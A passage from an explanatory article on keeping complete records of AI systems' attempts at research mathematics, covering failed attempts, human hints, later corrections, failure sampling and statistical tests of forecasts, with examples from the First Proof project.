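| Model version, tools, budget and reason for stopping | Mistaking a better model or a larger budget for the effect of more users |
| Queries, hints and corrections by people | Crediting the model with the user's contribution |
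| An anonymous label for each user, and the source of any borrowed method | Treating copies as independent attempts |
| The test for success, and later corrections | Counting old solutions or faulty proofs as new results |

Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days of its October release, so a record based only on the original announcement would have the wrong number of successes.

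A company can estimate how many failures there were without keeping them all. Suppose it keeps every success and a random one in 1,000 of the failures. If the sample contains 500 failures, there were about 500,000 in total, with a standard error of less than 5%. This works only if the company chooses the sample at random, because nobody knows what share of all failures users report.

A forecast can be shown to be wrong if the number of attempts is known. For example, a forecast of one success in 100,000 attempts implies ten successes in a million. If the forecast is right and the attempts are independent, the actual number will almost always be between 4 and 17, so a count of 40 would be strong evidence against it. Knowing only that somebody has succeeded is a much weaker test, because even if the true success probability were 100 times lower than forecast, a million attempts would have about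 a 10% chance of producing at least one success.

To test a forecast about the most effective query, researchers need the query's exact text as well as a count, so that they can run it many times. A query that worked once may have a 90% chance of success or a very small one. Forecasters also need to publish their prediction before they see the results, because otherwise they may choose whichever method happens to fit.

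Records of this kind already exist on a small scale. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours each to solve ten problems without human input. It published the problems, answers, source code, costs, system logs and referees' reports. These records show that GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems on its own for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built around it, solved nine for $1,888.

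The project's first round, in February, shows how easily such information gets lost. OpenAI said an unreleased model might have solved five of the ten problems, but The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model while it worked and had not kept clear records of the transcripts.

Five systems and ten problems are far too few to test a forecast about millions of users. The companies that run the models are best placed to build a larger record, because their logs can include failed attempts that users never report.
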